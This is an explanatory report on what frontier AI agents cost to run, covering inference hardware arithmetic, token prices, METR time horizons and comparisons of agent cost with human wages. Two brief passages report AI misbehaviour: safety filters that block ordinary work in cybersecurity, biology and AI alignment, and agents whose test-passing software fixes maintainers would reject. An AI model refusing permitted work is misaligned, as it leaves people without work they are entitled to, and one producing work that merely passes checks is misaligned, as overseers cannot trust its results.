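# Expensive AI Systems: Which Jobs They Can Fill and How Fast Their Numbers Can Grow

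## What does it mean for an AI system to be expensive to run?

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large mathematical models that learn from text, images and other data. These models follow instructions to produce writing or computer code, or to take actions on a computer. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models at any given time, known as frontier models. Frontier models cost a great deal to build, and they continue to cost money as long as people use them. The running cost affects which tasks an employer would give to a model rather than a person. The hardware that models run on contributes to this cost and also limits how many can work at the same time.

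### Training and inference

To train a model, a developer runs a huge quantity of data through a datacenter full of specialised chips and adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the output is good enough to sell. Training the most advanced models costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer pays this once per model, no matter how many people use it.

Inference means running a trained model to do work, and every task adds to its cost. Most older software, such as a spreadsheet program, costs almost nothing to provide to one more customer once it has been written, because any computer can run it easily. A frontier model uses expensive chips the whole time it is answering. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, needs 100 billion to 600 billion arithmetic operations for each token it produces.

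A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, roughly three quarters of an English word, and developers usually charge by the token. Epoch AI put the price of GPT-5's output at 10 dollars per million tokens. At that rate a 600-word page costs less than a cent.

The cost of running a model rises when it works as an agent, carrying out many steps on its own with tools such as a browser or a code editor. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, describes it filling in online forms, updating customer records, doing research on the web, and installing and testing software. At each step the agent uses tokens to read the screen, decide what to do next and do it, and the customer never reads many of those tokens. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to one million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, at a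 cost of $1 to $10.

A model's weights are, in effect, a file that the developer can load onto many sets of chips once training is over. Each running instance is a copy that starts with everything the model learned in training. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, describes on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* how it tests a model by launching six independent runs of every task. This comes to about 1,000 runs, which in theory take about a day. Each copy needs its own share of computing time, so a thousand copies working on a thousand similar tasks cost about a thousand times as much as one copy working on one task.

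Compute means computing capacity, measured either in chips or in calculations per second. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100 equivalents. A chip with twice the capacity of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, counts as two. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents in 2025, with a plausible range of 800,000 to 1.4 million. About 44% of them handled inference, and the rest were used for training and experiments. A developer that wants to run more copies of its current model may therefore have to use chips that it needs to develop the next one.

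### How large a task can an agent finish?

The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and times them. Agents then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time people needed, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

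GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take an expert about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chances varied widely between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These times measure how long the expert takes, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

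In March 2025, the best public models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and finds that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

The trend is more certain than the number of hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that human completion times in the new set are mostly estimates. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had already warned against taking long horizons literally. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer, reanalysed the trend in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found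 that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every assumption tried, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the new tasks share that weakness, the 27-hour figure could be anything from about 12 to 62 hours.

A horizon also describes tidier work than most jobs involve. METR gives its agents self-contained software tasks with clear criteria for success, and compares them with people who are new to the project, more like freelancers than established staff. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published on work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam criticizes the extrapolations and not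 METR's own measurements, so the comparison does not refute the 27 hours. But it suggests that an employer should not read that figure as three days of an experienced employee's work.

### The cost ratio

An employer choosing between an agent and a person can put the money side of the choice into one number:

cost ratio = what the AI costs to complete a task ÷ what a person costs to complete the same task

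Whether an AI agent counts as expensive depends on the job, even if its price per token stays the same. Suppose an agent uses 5 dollars' worth of tokens to find and repair a fault in a program, and an engineer would need two hours at 50 dollars an hour. The cost ratio, which is the agent's cost divided by the human's, is 5 ÷ 100, or 0.05. Suppose the same agent also uses 5 dollars' worth of tokens to sort a folder of receipts, which an office assistant finishes in ten minutes for 3 dollars. The ratio is then about 1.7, and an employer who looks only at cost keeps the assistant.

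The cost of completing a task includes the cost of failed attempts. If the agent repairs the program in only half of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will need two on average. This doubles the ratio to 0.1, not counting the cost of paying a person to check which attempt succeeded. But retrying doesn't always help. On the third of tasks where GPT-5 failed every time, further attempts would only have added to the cost.

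Longer time horizons also affect the cost ratio, by raising the wage cost of the tasks an AI system can do. At 50 to 100 dollars an hour, the range Epoch AI uses for a software engineer's pay, a 27-hour task costs 1,350 to 2,700 dollars in wages. An agent could use several hundred dollars' worth of tokens on that task and still be much cheaper, provided that it succeeds often enough. A new model may therefore cost far more per task than its predecessor and still have a lower cost ratio, because it takes on work that is worth more.

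### Two claims about expensive systems

One claim is that high running costs will keep the best systems in a few specialised jobs. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Writing for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, they describe a benchmark of 206 tasks from the fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design, quantitative trading, law, cybersecurity and biology, but not government or real estate. They judge that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, and they expect AI's impact to become more uneven across the economy as models advance.

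They give that judgement as their reason for choosing the fields, and do not derive it from a comparison with wages. Testing it requires cost ratios for each job. It also applies only to the most capable and costly models. Cheaper models are also on sale, and on Kan and colleagues' own chart of score against cost, V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is among the best buys at the very low end.

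The other claim is that new hardware can multiply copies of an AI system faster than anyone can train people. Epoch AI argues that the industry can double the number of AI chips in a year, much faster than the human population can grow. OpenAI's spending on compute rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025, though Epoch AI adds that such growth may slow.

The contrast is sharper for skilled work. The professionals whom METR hires to time its tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most of them attended a leading university. Doubling the number of such people means waiting for others to get the same education and experience, while doubling the number of copies of a trained model takes chips, electricity and a building, since the skill is already in the weights. Epoch AI extends this argument to conclude that the economy could grow many times faster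 than it does today if AI could fully substitute for human workers, which Epoch AI says AI cannot yet do.

Both claims could be true at once. An AI system might be too expensive to use outside a few well-paid fields, yet its copies could eventually outnumber the people working in those fields. Or its cost might fall so sharply that AI becomes cheaper than people in most office jobs, while there are far too few chips to run enough copies to fill them.

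### Capability, cost and hardware

When an employer has no AI system in a job, the obstacle may be capability, cost or hardware.

Capability is the obstacle if the system cannot do the job to an acceptable standard at any price. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. The two models in the title scored highest on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. Even in the fields that Kan and colleagues selected for their value, GPT-6.2 Astra led with a score of only 19.3%, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 16.4%. Some of the shortfall comes from the developers' safety filters, which sometimes block work in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, so customers in those fields may be unable to use a model even for work it is capable of doing.

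Cost is the obstacle if the system can do the job but has a cost ratio above 1, as with the receipts in the invented example. A lower price per token, a model that needs fewer tokens, or a rise in the assistant's pay would remove the obstacle.

Hardware limits deployment if the cost ratio is below 1 and employers want more copies than the available chips can run. For example, a firm might want to run 10,000 copies at a fifth of the wage when its supplier has capacity for only 1,000. Cutting the price would worsen the shortage by increasing demand. Only more chips or models that need less compute per task would relieve it.

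The two claims are about cost and hardware. They assume that a system can do the work and don't forecast what future models will be able to do. However, capability, cost and hardware supply are not fully separate. An agent that succeeds on one attempt in five can still finish a job if its failures are random and easy to spot, but it will use five times the token cost of a single attempt on average, so its weak capability appears as a high cost ratio. A chip shortage can also look like a cost problem if suppliers respond by raising prices.

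One way to tell whether the obstacle is capability, cost or hardware is to imagine giving the employer an unlimited budget for tokens. If the agent still fails, the obstacle is capability. If the agent succeeds but the employer would not have paid the going price, the obstacle is cost. If the employer would pay that price but cannot get the copies of the agent, the obstacle is a shortage of hardware.

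## What determines the cost of an hour of AI work?

The supplier of an AI model pays for chips by the hour, and customers usually pay by the token. The cost of an hour's work by one copy of the model therefore depends on how many tokens that copy reads and writes in the hour, and on how many tokens the chips can process in total for all the users who share them.

### Reading the input and writing the output

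Before a model writes anything, it processes all the input tokens in parallel. This stage is called prefill. For each token, the model calculates two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses later to look up what came earlier in the text. The chips store these lists in the KV cache so the model doesn't have to process the whole text again each time it adds a token.

The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. Each new token depends on the one before, so the model can't write them all in parallel. For every token, the chips must fetch the model's weights and the request's KV cache from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside the processor.

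During prefill, the chips fetch the weights once and apply them to thousands of tokens, so their calculation speed is the limit. During decode, they fetch the same weights to produce a single token, and the processors spend most of their time waiting for data. The limit is then memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processors.

Suppliers waste less of this time by batching, or serving many users together. The chips can then fetch the weights once to produce a token for every user in the batch, but they still have to fetch each user's KV cache separately.

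Speculative decoding also gets more tokens out of each fetch from memory. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass and accepts those that match its own predictions. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the best versions triple decode speed at a given batch size. They don't speed up prefill, so total output rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.

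### How many tokens can one rack produce?

Epoch AI worked through the arithmetic for Kimi K2.6, the most capable open model on its index in May 2026. K2.6's developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, plans to retire the K2 series by the end of December, according to Kimi's *Model Pricing*, but the same method works for any model whose design is public. K2.6 has about 1 trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. It uses 32 billion of them for any one token.

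The example uses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips that can together read 576 terabytes per second from memory. At that rate, reading all 500 gigabytes of weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds.

Suppose that B users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000 in return. Epoch AI adds up the time the rack needs for calculation and the time it needs for moving data:

calculation = 1B for prefill + 0.5B for decode = 1.5B milliseconds

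data movement = 869 + 0.5B milliseconds

The 869 milliseconds is the total time spent fetching the weights, once for prefill and 1,000 times for decode, and it is the same for one user as for hundreds. The 0.5B term is the time spent fetching the users' KV caches.

A rack can calculate and move data at the same time. While one batch is waiting on memory, the idle processors can start to read the input of the next batch, a technique called chunked prefill. The slower of the two processes then sets the time for a full cycle:

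cycle time = the larger of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B milliseconds

output tokens per second = 1,000 × B ÷ cycle time in seconds

| Users (B) | Calculation (ms) | Data movement (ms) | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 919 | 109,000 | 1,088 |
| 400 | 600 | 1,069 | 374,000 | 935 |
| 869 | 1,304 | 1,304 | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,869 | 667,000 | 333 |

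With few users, the rack spends nearly all its time fetching weights. Each added user lengthens the cycle by only half a millisecond and yields another 1,000 tokens, so total output rises steeply. Calculation and data movement take equal time when 1.5B = 869 + 0.5B, or B = 869. Beyond that point, calculation takes longer, and each added user lengthens the cycle by 1.5 milliseconds and yields another 1,000 tokens. The rack was already producing tokens at that rate, so total output stops rising and every user's answer arrives more slowly.

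These are ideal figures. Epoch AI's full model, which includes speculative decoding and represents the overlap between calculation and data movement in more detail, gives a little over 600,000 tokens per second. Epoch AI then compared its predictions with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, an earlier model with the same core design. The predictions fit best with the chips at 65% of their advertised calculating speed and 30% of their advertised memory bandwidth, and with a delay of 5 milliseconds at each step. With those losses, a rack produces about 400,000 output tokens per second.

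That figure is still an extrapolation, because the largest test runs used far fewer chips than a full rack. Before the correction, the model predicted five times the measured speed on average, though its predictions were closer for high-output runs.

### From tokens to dollars

According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a chip in an NVL72 rack costs about $4.00 an hour to rent at retail, so the full rack of 72 chips costs about $288 an hour. At 400,000 output tokens per second, the rack produces 1.44 billion an hour, at a cost of about $0.20 per million. This includes the cost of reading eight input tokens for every output token.

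A very large cloud company that owns its racks pays much less. SemiAnalysis estimates such a company's cost at $1.86 per chip-hour, including servers, electricity, datacenter space and financing, which works out to about 9 cents per million tokens. The gap between this cost and the rental price can change quickly because rents rise and fall with demand. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes surge pricing in the rental market and the firm's own trouble finding chips to rent.

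Both figures are for a full rack. In the table above, a rack with 100 users produces about a sixth as many tokens as one with 869, but it costs the same to rent, so each token costs about six times as much. A supplier with steady traffic from millions of customers can keep its batches full all day. A company that runs its own copy of an open model for a few dozen employees usually can't, so it may pay more per token than the supplier would charge.

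### The effect of long context

Context length is the number of tokens a model uses as input when it produces the next one. Agents tend to need long contexts because they accumulate files, screen contents and notes on their earlier steps. Epoch AI estimates that the average request has about 6,000 input tokens across general use and about 25,000 in agentic coding, and that coding sessions can easily reach several hundred thousand.

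Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens per second the world's GB200 chips and newer GB300 chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if all of them had been running K2.6. The last column below shows the $0.20 figure for a rented rack scaled by the same proportions.

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second, all GB200 and GB300 chips | Hardware cost per million output tokens |
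|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | $0.20 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | $0.67 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | $8.00 |

Capacity falls 40-fold from the shortest requests to the longest, although the input is only 16 times as long. The model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so the computation for this step grows with the square of the input's length. Long inputs also reduce the benefit of batching. At 25,000 tokens, a rack reaches its maximum output with 130 users instead of 869.

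The 40-fold drop probably makes a long agent session look more expensive than it is. Epoch AI treats every request as a single exchange in which the model reads all its input from scratch. An agent on its fiftieth step has already read most of its context, and if the supplier has kept the KV cache, it only needs to prefill what is new. Long context remains expensive, though, because the agent still has to fetch the whole cache from memory for every token it writes.

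Developers can also design models that need a smaller cache. K2.6 stores its keys and values in compressed form, which roughly quadruples the calculation needed to compare tokens during decode but greatly reduces the amount of data to move. This is worthwhile when the processors would otherwise be idle while waiting for data. Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells access to AI models, reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash needs a quarter as much cache per token as V4 Flash, the model it replaced.

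### Current list prices

Most developers publish one price for input the model must process from scratch, a much lower one for cached input, and a higher one for output. The table gives standard prices in dollars per million tokens. The figures for Fable 5.2 come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, those for GPT-6.2 Astra from TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra*, and those for Gemini 4 from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The last two rows are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The prices for V4 Pro come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, and those for V4.1 Flash come from Yotta Labs.

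| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | One hour of agent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $10.58 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $11.09 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon or Argon | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $5.54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (peak hours) | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | $1.44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (peak hours) | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | $0.36 |

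The last column is a worked example for an agent that writes 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI takes as roughly the slowest speed users find acceptable. Working without pauses, the agent writes 126,000 tokens in an hour. If it reads 25,000 tokens and writes 1,000 at each step, it takes 126 steps and reads 3.15 million input tokens. The example treats 80% of that input as cached, a share Epoch AI uses in a similar calculation, and leaves out any fee for storing the cache.

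On these assumptions, an hour of Fable 5.2 costs $5.04 for output, $5.04 for fresh input and 50 cents for cached input. Without caching, the same hour would cost about $30. How well an agent's software reuses its context can therefore affect the cost as much as the choice between two leading models.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge five times as much for output tokens as for fresh input tokens, partly because output takes more computing time. In Epoch AI's example, processing 8,000 input tokens (prefill) takes 1 millisecond of calculation and generating 1,000 output tokens (decode) takes half a millisecond. An output token therefore needs four times as much calculation as an input token, before counting the time spent fetching weights.

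Prices also vary widely among a single company's models. In an earlier version of OpenAI's price list for its GPT-6 models, a million output tokens cost $50 from GPT-6 Astra and 50 cents from GPT-6 Luna, a model for simple, high-volume tasks.

The cost of a finished task depends on both the model's hourly cost and how long it takes. A model that costs twice as much per hour but finishes in a third of the time costs a third less per task. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* reports that GPT-6 Astra had a higher price per token than earlier models but a lower estimated cost per task, because it used far fewer output tokens in several evaluations.

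### Why do prices differ from costs?

At the hardware cost worked out above for 25,000-token requests, renting chips for the same hour of agent work on K2.6 would cost about 8 cents, even without caching. An hour of Fable 5.2 costs more than 100 times as much at list price. Fable 5.2 is a different model and may be much larger, so this ratio doesn't measure Anthropic's profit. Epoch AI notes that outsiders know little about how closed frontier models are designed.

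The price of K2.6 itself is a fairer comparison. Moonshot charged $4.00 per million output tokens, which Epoch AI guesses was close to cost. The rack calculation gives 20 cents for short requests and 67 cents for typical coding requests, and exceeds $4.00 only when the context is very long. Either Moonshot's profit margin was higher than Epoch AI guesses, or its chips were older, less busy or less efficient than a full GB200 rack. The 20 cents is best read as the cost a well-run supplier could achieve with short requests.

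Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's gross margin on its GPT models is 50%, so half of what customers pay is left after the cost of serving them. If that also holds for GPT-6.2 Astra, output that sells for $40 costs OpenAI about $20 to produce. The company can spend the remaining $20 or so on training and research, which the hourly cost of a rack doesn't include.

Customers also pay extra for speed. A supplier can answer faster by putting fewer users in each batch, but the rack then produces fewer tokens in total. Anthropic charges double for a fast mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast. A task then costs twice as much, but an hour costs up to five times as much, or about $53 in the worked example, because the agent uses more tokens per hour. OpenAI charges double for GPT-6.2 Astra's fast mode and triple for a faster one called Ultrafast. TrustList expects the price of Ultrafast to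 rise to six times the standard price in March 2027. Requests with more than 272,000 input tokens cost twice the usual rate for input and one and a half times the usual rate for output.

Customers who can wait pay less, because a rack costs its owner nearly as much when it is idle as when it is busy. OpenAI halves the price of GPT-6.2 Astra for work submitted in batches, and Kimi charges 60% of the standard price for batch work on its K3 models. DeepSeek charges half price outside seven peak hours each weekday. An employer who can delay an agent's work until the evening may therefore pay half as much for the same output.

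### Subsidised subscriptions

Many people pay for AI by the month rather than by the token, and heavy users get far more than they pay for. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis ran long coding and agent tasks on several plans until it used up the weekly limits. TechSpot reported that fully using a $200 monthly ChatGPT plan would cost as much as $14,000 a month at list prices, and fully using a $200 Claude plan would cost about $8,000.

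These are upper limits on what a customer can get, and they overstate what the companies spend, since list prices include a margin. If that margin is 50%, as Epoch AI guesses, the ChatGPT plan would cost OpenAI up to $7,000 to serve. Most subscribers use much less than their limit, and the companies depend on this. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a notice from Anthropic about new weekly limits, which the company expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. One user on a $200 plan had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage".

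Heavy use still takes up a large share of the hardware. *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) gives rough figures in which subscriptions bring in 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take up over 40% of its inference compute. On those figures, a chip serving subscribers earns about a sixth as much as one serving other customers. Megalaa, Kan and Patel regard the subsidy as marketing that can still make economic sense.

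A subscription's price is therefore a poor guide to what AI work costs. Each plan works like a stock of credits, which different models and types of token use up at different rates, and Megalaa and colleagues point out that a company can change those rates without notice. OpenAI has already halved the usage it allows on its $200 plan.

Anthropic has largely stopped charging business customers flat fees. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* describes a change from plans at $40 or $200 per user per month to an access fee of $10 or $20, with all usage charged by the token. The old plans made money only if most users consumed a small part of what they had paid for, and automated agents consume far more than a person typing questions. An employer who wants agents to work all day will probably pay close to the list price.

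## How does the cost of AI compare with a person's on the same task?

At list prices, an hour of Fable 5.2 costs about $11, far less than an hour of a software engineer's time. But the two may do very different amounts of work in an hour. It is fairer to divide the agent's cost for a task by the number of hours a person would need to do it.

Estimates of AI's cost relative to a person's on the same task vary widely. For models released in 2025, one analysis found that the best agents cost about as much as an engineer or more, while another found that they cost a few percent as much. Both used data from METR.

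### Ord's hourly cost

The philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) whether longer time horizons resulted partly from rising spending. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of running it on a task as long as its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. If a model has a two-hour horizon and a two-hour task costs $20 to run, its hourly cost is $10, however long the model takes.

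If agents complete tasks three times as long each year and the cost per task also triples, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost per task grows faster than task length, the best agents become less competitive with people on cost even as they become more capable. Ord had some reason to suspect that cost was growing faster, because over seven years models had grown about 4,000 times larger and used about 100,000 times as many tokens per task, though efficiency gains offset part of that growth.

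Ord compared the costs using a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which shows the time horizon each model reached as the budget per task rose. He didn't use METR's total spending on each model, because METR runs a model until its performance stops improving and sometimes spends many times more than it needs to get there. Both of the chart's axes are logarithmic, so any line with a slope of 1 represents a constant hourly cost. The human curve is close to such a line, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task, while the models' curves climb steeply and then flatten.

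On each curve Ord marked a "sweet spot", where the model's hourly cost is lowest. Up to that point, spending 10% more extends the horizon by more than 10%, but after it the same increase extends the horizon by less and less. He also marked a "saturation point", where spending 10% more extends the horizon by only 1%. He calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary.

The table shows some of the costs that Ord read off the chart. The cost ratios are based on his figure of $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

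| Model | Where on its curve | Cost per hour of human work | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.003 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | $13 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 45-minute tasks | $13 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 | 1.0 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Sweet spot | $40 | 0.33 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | 2.9 |

In the GPT-5 rows, costs rise steeply near the plateau. A 45-minute task at $13 an hour costs about $10, and a two-hour task at $120 an hour costs $240. A horizon 2.7 times as long therefore costs about 24 times as much.

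Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point, though the correlation at the sweet spot was weak. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that some models were already close to human cost. If so, practical use of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend, because employers could not afford to keep up with it.

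Ord doubted some of the data. The most expensive models on the chart were OpenAI's, and he thought their true costs might be several times lower because METR had estimated their prices from those of an older model, o1. If o3's cost were a third of the estimated $350, it would match the human rate. A second METR chart, which measures tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest, which is consistent with the price estimates being too high. Ord also had only a few models to compare, and he had not plotted hourly cost against release date or calculated a trend line.

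Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also points out that every model in Ord's comparison was among the best available when it came out. His chart can therefore provide evidence about the cost of new frontier models, but not about how long they stay expensive.

### The cost of successful runs

A 2026 reanalysis of METR's public data reached the opposite conclusion. For most runs, METR recorded how many tokens the model used but not what they cost, so the reanalysis estimated the cost by multiplying the token count by the average of the model's input and output prices. It divided this estimate by the human cost of the task, then calculated each model's median ratio across its successful runs on tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as its horizon.

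The frontier models of the time cost about 3% as much as a person on the same task. This ratio did not trend upward as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

At Ord's human rate of $120 an hour, 3% is $3.60 per hour of human work. Other figures are similar. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses $1 to $10 worth of tokens on an hour-long software task, which is between 1% and 8% of $120. The $11 for an hour of Fable 5.2 is about 9% if the agent works no faster than a person, and about 2% if it works four times as fast.

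The reanalysis also tested what happens to the trend when employers will pay no more than a set fraction of the human cost. It defined an affordable horizon as the longest task on which a model has at least a 50% chance of succeeding at a cost under that cap. If a model completes 60% of two-hour tasks, and 90% of those successes cost less than the cap, the combined chance is 54%, so two hours is within its affordable horizon.

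The tightest cap was 1/32 of the human cost, so an agent could spend at most $7.50 on a two-hour task that would cost $240 in wages. Some models dropped out at that level, but the affordable horizon still doubled about every three months. The doubling time was between 3.0 and 3.3 months under every cap and with no cap. If rising spending relative to wages had been driving the trend, a tight cap should have slowed it much more.

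### Why the two estimates differ

In the chart Ord used, the budget caps the model's spending on each task, and runs that reach the cap unfinished count as failures. METR fits a single curve to the results on tasks of all lengths, so a success on a very long task also raises the 50% horizon. A model can reach its full horizon only if it completes some tasks much longer than that horizon, and the cap has to be high enough to pay for them.

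If an agent costs $2 per hour of human work on tasks of every length, a four-hour task costs $8, and the agent fails all four-hour tasks under any lower spending cap. If its horizon reaches 1.6 hours only once those tasks count as successes, Ord's method divides $8 by 1.6 and gives an hourly cost of $5, two and a half times the true figure.

The gap in the real data is much larger. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but its horizon reached that range only with a budget of more than $10 per task. According to the reanalysis, Ord's method overstated the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64 across the models examined.

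The four-hour example accounts for only a small part of that. Above $10 per task, most of GPT-5's gains came from tasks of four to 16 hours, which widens the mismatch. The rest presumably comes from differences in cost between runs, because the cap has to cover an unusually expensive success while the median describes a typical one.

Ord's figure is better understood as the budget an employer would have to authorise for each task to get everything a model can do, though few tasks would use all of it. The reanalysis has a better method for estimating the average bill. It also covers more models than Ord did and doesn't price o3 and GPT-5 as if they were o1.

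### How far could the 3% be wrong?

The reanalysis's headline figure of 3% covers only successful runs, but an employer also pays for failed ones. If attempts at the 50% horizon are independent, there is on average one failure for every success. The 3% then becomes 6% if a failed run costs the same as a successful one, or 18% if agents persist before failing and a failed run costs five times as much. In the reanalysis, including failed runs raised the median for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs had cost a lot, and changed it little for most other models.

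Among tasks of the same length, agents may also succeed mainly on those that need few tokens. The reanalysis acknowledges this and, as a partial check, looks at cost ratios at each model's 80% horizon, where the model completes most tasks and its successes are therefore less limited to the cheap ones. Those ratios were still well below 1, although o1-preview and o1 were notably more expensive. Selection probably also explains why cost ratios fell as tasks got longer, since the long tasks that models completed were likely the cheap ones.

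Token prices are a smaller concern. The data don't separate input tokens from output tokens, so the reanalysis assumed equal amounts of each. This could overstate the cost of an agent that keeps rereading a long context, because it mostly uses input tokens, which are cheaper. But the approximation was reasonable on the few tasks for which METR had recorded exact costs.

The ratio divides the AI's cost by a person's wages for the same task, so errors in the human times would affect it directly. If those times were off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 in either direction, a ratio of 3% could become anything from about 1.3% to 7%. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. Accounting for the failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, which suggests that METR's times understate what an employer would pay people for the same work, and that the true cost ratio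 is lower.

A run can also pass METR's checks without producing work an employer would accept. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. The software's maintainers would not have accepted about half of the recent agents' solutions that passed the automatic tests. If only half of an agent's successes are usable, the cost per usable result at least doubles.

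Under pessimistic assumptions, costly failures raise AI's cost to 18% of the human cost. Adding unusable successes raises it to 36%, and adding a 2.3-fold error in the human times raises it to 83%. This leaves out the wages of whoever checks the work, but it would be surprising if all three errors were this large at once. For self-contained software tasks within a model's reach, AI was therefore very probably cheaper than a person, and probably many times cheaper.

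### A budget at which people become the better buy

Time horizons are measured on tasks that an agent either completes or doesn't. Much research and engineering is open-ended, because a program can always run faster and a design can always improve. In July 2026, METR proposed measuring agents on this kind of work by their expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more for the money at smaller budgets, while the person does at larger ones.

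If s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x dollars and s_H(x) is the person's, METR defines the measure as:

expenditure horizon = the largest x at which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

The budget includes the computing time for experiments as well as tokens and wages.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Every entry uses eight H100 chips and must reach the same accuracy at predicting text, but contestants can change almost anything about the training method. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

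To estimate what people's improvements cost, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors. They recalled spending about 140 hours, mostly on ideas that failed, to set six records that together gave a 9.8% speedup. That is about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion. Its estimate was about 10 hours per 1%, but its figures for the six records were well below the contributors' own. Correcting for this raised the estimate to about 16 hours. METR valued the time at $150 an hour and rounded the human cost to $2,500 for each 1% speedup.

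This is probably too low, because METR left out about 500 hours that one of the two contributors also reported spending on thinking and talking about ideas over the year. Spread over that contributor's 18 records, those hours add about 28 to each, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contributors had counted.

METR then gave the record-holding program from March 2026 to six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model worked alone for up to five days with a budget of about $10,000 and access to 32 H100 chips. Training times vary randomly between runs, so METR later took each solution that seemed to make progress and re-ran it more than 40 times.

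The speedups that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found were only noise, and both models had expenditure horizons of zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speedup, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. At METR's rate, people would have achieved a speedup of about 4% for $10,000.

### What made the agents expensive?

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so tokens accounted for only about $1,000 to $3,000 of each $10,000. The human contributors were much more frugal, usually testing ideas on a single chip and each spending only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. METR left that spending out of the human cost. METR thinks its setup was inefficient, because the agents had constant access to the chips and ran many experiments.

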